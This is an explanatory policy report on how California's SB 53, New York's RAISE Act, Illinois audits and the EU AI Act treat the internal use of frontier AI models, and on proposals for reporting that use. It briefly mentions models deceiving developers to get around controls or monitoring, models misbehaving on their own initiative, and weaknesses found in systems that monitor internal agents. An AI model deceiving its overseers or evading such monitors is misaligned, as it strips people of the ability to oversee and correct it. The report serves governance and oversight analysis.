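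The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The July breach of Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI in this way. The incident reporting form does include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

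An earlier draft of SB 53 included a provision on publishing assessments of internal use, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (August 2025). In September, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis reproduced in California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). Legislators therefore chose to keep the summaries secret. The final law exempts them from public records requests and directs the Office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

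SB 53 also protects certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They don't have to wait for a quarterly deadline or a model release. But an employee worried only that research had become too fast would have to connect that concern to one of the dangers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The September amendments also removed contractors from this protection.

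### New York and Illinois

Delaney and colleagues describe the RAISE Act's provisions on internal use as substantially identical to California's. A developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a section that requires confidential quarterly summaries. The Act will therefore give a second government similar information, but it won't inform the public any sooner.

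Illinois goes further in requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. The state will receive the full audit reports and the public will get redacted summaries, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits will check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so they could reveal that a company skipped an assessment before using a model internally, though perhaps a year later.

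### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must count the capability to automate AI research, which the California definition leaves out, among the sources of systemic risk they assess. They also have to tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. They may go ahead with developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Developers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

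These duties apply throughout the life of a model that the Act covers, so a developer preparing a model for the European market must start assessing it before release. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is only ever used inside the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines the arguments on both sides.

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems, which combine a model with tools, interfaces and other software. It applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives an unreleased coding agent to staff in a European office seems to fit that description. The Act also applies to organizations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign developers if the output of their systems is used in the EU. This last provision could cover a model that runs only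 in California if the developer's European staff use the research it produces.

General-purpose models, the ones subject to the Act's duties on systemic risk, are harder to bring under the Act. It covers them once a company places them on the market, and few people would describe in-house use that way. Pistillo's main answer relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal research agents usually work this way, because a model needs access to code and computing power to run experiments. Pistillo adds that excluding such models would be odd, because the Act would cover a company's weaker in-house systems but not its most capable ones.

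Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which any in-house business use places a model on the market. European Commission guidelines support this reading by listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example. But Pistillo doubts that it fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and it would remove most of the difference between placing a model on the market and putting it into service.

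The strongest arguments against coverage come from the Act's exceptions:

- The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.
- Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
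- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system is put into service or placed on the market.

Pistillo thinks Article 2(8) exempts building and testing a model, but not later using that model to build others. Article 2(6) is harder to interpret because the Act never defines scientific research. The Act does contrast it with product-oriented research, and Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from the EU's rules on chemicals. Under those rules, scientific research is done in controlled conditions with less than a ton of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a model that makes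 the company's chips run more efficiently would not.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. Some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without limiting its scale. A test based on purpose alone is also imprecise, since a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product.

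The case that the Act covers AI research at the largest developers seems stronger. They use their strongest models for many kinds of work and often sell them later, so scientific research is rarely the "sole" purpose. Anthropic used even Model 2, which it did not plan to release, for coding and generating data. The exemption for purely internal processes also becomes harder to claim as a developer relies more on a model to build its products. But a company might avoid the Act by restricting a model and everything it produces to offices outside Europe, and nobody has settled what "in the Union" requires. Until a court or the Commission decides, a developer can plausibly claim that it need not tell the AI Office anything about a model it uses only in-house.

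### Enforcement in late 2026

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including failing to publish required documents, making false statements about compliance and failing to report incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, one such penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The publicity would probably matter more than the money.

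California is still working out how to apply the law. Early on, the Office of Emergency Services had no official reporting system and gave developers contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described implementation as still at its beginning. The state had yet to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. The paper also lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges the state still needs to address, which fits with its absence from the definition of catastrophic risk.

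This part of the law is hard to judge from outside because the summaries are secret. The public couldn't distinguish a two-page summary that the Office filed without comment from a thorough one that it questioned closely. The prohibition on materially false statements has limited force here, because the people best placed to notice one can't read the summaries. The Office does have some specialist knowledge, since one of Singer's co-authors has joined it.

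*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18, California recommended further legislation, including safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers. Ongoing oversight could cover internal use more directly than a quarterly summary, but a recommendation is not binding.

### Two proposals for reports on internal use

The laws let developers decide what to put in their summaries. Two groups of researchers tried to fill this gap in 2026. Delaney and colleagues wrote a reporting standard meant to satisfy all three sets of rules, and Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions for developers to answer.

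| | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those riskier than any the developer has publicly deployed | Those that do privileged work, such as AI research, even if they are also public |
| Content | An argument, with evidence, that internal use is acceptably safe | Answers to 15 questions on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance |
| Timing | Within 14 days if the previous argument no longer holds; otherwise every three months | At each significant change, and at least every 90 days |
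| Recipients | Regulators, with a redacted summary for the public | The public in outline; regulators and trusted evaluators in detail |

Delaney and colleagues worry about models that misbehave on their own initiative and about employees who misuse or steal them. For each danger, the developer would discuss means (whether the model or person could cause the harm), motive and opportunity. If any of the three had become more worrying since the last report, the developer would have to make its case again. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain any evidence it left out.

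Their list of evidence includes several measures of AI's role in research:

- the share of tasks in the company's own codebase that the model can solve
- the computing power spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
- spending on AI for research, compared with researchers' salaries
- the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance

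Delaney and colleagues think such reporting would help governments and the public notice early that AI progress is speeding up. But they list these measures as evidence of whether a model has the means to do harm. A developer could report that research was going twice as fast and still conclude that internal use was safe, because its model was well behaved and its staff were trustworthy. The proposal would therefore reveal the acceleration without requiring the developer to justify it.

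Charnock and colleagues ask more about how the company uses a model. They want developers to report what share of their internal AI computing goes to internally deployed models, whether these models work for seconds, hours or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They consider the last question one of their four most important, along with how internal models differ in capability from public ones. A fall in the share of reviewed changes would be a useful warning that people were handing over control of research, though it wouldn't by itself show that research had become faster.

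Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running, but decided this mattered less than what the models were doing. That choice makes sense for judging how dangerous a particular model is. But without a start date, outsiders can't calculate the reporting gap or tell whether a company has relied on a model for a week or six months.

The second proposal's broader scope covers cases that the first could miss. Suppose a company has already released its strongest model and then lets it rewrite the training code without human review. The model is no more capable than before, so the company might decide that Delaney and colleagues' standard doesn't require a report, although they do count removing oversight features as a reason to report. Charnock and colleagues would require a report on any new privileged use, even if the developer thought its earlier safety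 argument covered the risk.

### A model in internal use for 42 days

Mythos Preview is an example of what the 14-day rule would have changed. The model was more capable than any public one, so the proposal by Delaney and colleagues would have covered it. Its greater capability would also have weakened any safety argument based on what earlier models could not do. In the table, day 0 is the day staff received the model, and the incident on day 9 is hypothetical.

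| Day | Date | Event | What the regulator would have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | February 24 | Internal use begins | Nothing new |
| 14 | March 10 | Deadline for a full report | A stronger model is in use; early test results; what the model can access |
| 23 | March 19 | Deadline for an update if a serious incident occurred on day 9 | What happened and whether the safety argument still holds |
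| 42 | April 7 | Anthropic publishes its system card | The contents of the card, now also available to the public |

The regulator would have learned about the model up to 28 days earlier than it could have from the system card. If AI was making research 1.5 times as fast, the gap contained 21 extra days of progress, of which 7 would have come before the report and 14 after it. The public might not have gained as much, because the 14-day deadline applies only to the regulator's report. If the public summary had come out on the same day as that report, the reporting gap would have shrunk by two-thirds.

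The March 10 report would have contained less than the April card, because Anthropic might not yet have polled its staff on productivity or checked the early claims of major research contributions. But a regulator could have asked for that evidence as it came in.

By comparison, SB 53 guaranteed the state little information during those 42 days. If Anthropic's quarterly summary had been due on March 31, the state could have heard about the model on day 35, a week before the public announcement. If Anthropic had sent its summary on February 23, the next one would have been due on May 23, day 88, more than six weeks after the announcement. Either summary would have had to mention the model only if Anthropic had assessed catastrophic risk from using it internally.

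The proposal by Charnock and colleagues could have informed the public sooner, because developers would have to report after a significant change, and a new model in wide use for research is one. The 90-day backstop would not have applied, since the gap was only 42 days. But Charnock and colleagues don't define "significant" or say how many days a developer has to report after such a change. They also acknowledge that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports.

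The difference would be greater for a model that its developer never releases, because no announcement would end the wait. Under the 14-day rule, a regulator would have learned about Model 2 soon after staff began using it, regardless of the date of Anthropic's next Risk Report.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can examine an unreleased model directly, so they depend less on what a developer chooses to report. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call the resulting assessment of risk from internal use the first to cover several companies. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't directly require an outside evaluation.

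METR's report covers February and March 2026 and came out on May 19, 49 days after that period ended, so access before release didn't lead to immediate publication. If a model had entered internal use on February 24 and the report had been the public's only source, the public would have waited 84 days, twice the actual gap for Mythos Preview. But an exercise with its own schedule, unlike a system card, still produces a report if a company decides not to release a model.

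Pistillo quotes METR as finding that the most capable internal models were on average about two months ahead of the most capable public ones. This is a lead in capability, so it does not show that staff had used any particular model for two months. It does suggest that when outsiders can study only public models, their knowledge of the frontier is about two months out of date.

Evaluators have also tested companies' internal safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Such work gives outsiders better grounds for trusting a company's safeguards, but it doesn't measure acceleration. METR's autumn review of Anthropic, which did examine acceleration, took 11 weeks.

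In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period and can see how staff use a new model from the start, rather than receiving the finished model shortly before release. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's internal data when Amodei made his commitment, so that review isn't evidence of how Anthropic will carry out the commitment.

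OpenAI's first agreements, with METR and three other organizations, came on November 16, about two months after Altman's pledge. They could show whether OpenAI is losing control of its models, but they do not cover acceleration.

Embedding evaluators in a company helps the public only if they can report what they learn. An evaluator who sees on the fifth day of internal use that a model has transformed the company's research will know sooner than any regulator under SB 53. But if the evaluator's agreement with the company lets it delay publication until the model's release, everyone else will wait as long as before. A useful agreement would let evaluators tell a regulator promptly and would set a date by which they could publish, even if the company kept the right to remove trade secrets.

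### Objections and confidential reporting

Developers can object that reports on internal use would expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues agree that details of computing power or model families could reveal a company's strategy, including a new training run long before release. They suggest giving such details to regulators or auditors first and publishing them after a short delay, or publishing only normalized figures. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish. Where possible, they must describe and justify what they removed, and they must keep the full text for five years.

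Security is a more serious objection, because a detailed account of a company's monitoring could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training methods that shape a model's behavior, which a company can usually describe safely, and the specific safeguards that catch violations. Delaney and colleagues would put information on insider threats in a separate confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read the reports, so a company would have to consider its own models when deciding what to remove. Confidential reporting reduces these risks but doesn't eliminate them, because someone could steal the regulator's copy.

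Reports might also encourage a race. If a company revealed that it had shifted most of its computing power to automated research, competitors might feel pressure to do the same. Keeping the figures confidential would answer this objection well, provided they don't leak. The objection has also been weaker since September, when Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Either company would find it hard to argue that a regulator should not receive similar figures on a schedule.

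Companies of this size can probably manage the paperwork. Much of the material already exists in system cards and internal safety reviews, and both proposals allow a short report when little has changed. Anthropic's four versions of Mythos came out 72 days apart on average, so a full report on each would be only slightly more frequent than the quarterly reports already expected under SB 53. Reporting on experimental models and snapshots would add work, and a developer that had to report on every one might have less time to study the important ones.

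Confidential reports would still cause some embarrassment, because they might alarm regulators. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company may avoid examining its own practices closely if it has to disclose what it finds. Confidentiality reduces that temptation. Specific questions also help, because a company that must report what share of code changes its staff review has to find out.

Confidential reporting does less to address the concern about unseen acceleration. It would help a government prepare only if officials had the expertise to understand the report and the authority to act on it. It would also exclude independent researchers, who have found problems that developers missed in published findings. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders without access to the models would struggle to verify a report, even one that looked honest. They think companies have little incentive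 to mislead because company statements create a written record, but a confidential record can embarrass a company only if a regulator checks it.

Developers could publish the date on which a substantially stronger model entered broad internal use while keeping the sensitive details confidential. The date would reveal almost nothing about how they train or protect the model. Competitors would learn that the model exists, which is a real disadvantage for the developer, but a delay of a few weeks would reduce that disadvantage and still be far shorter than the seven months Anthropic's policy can allow.
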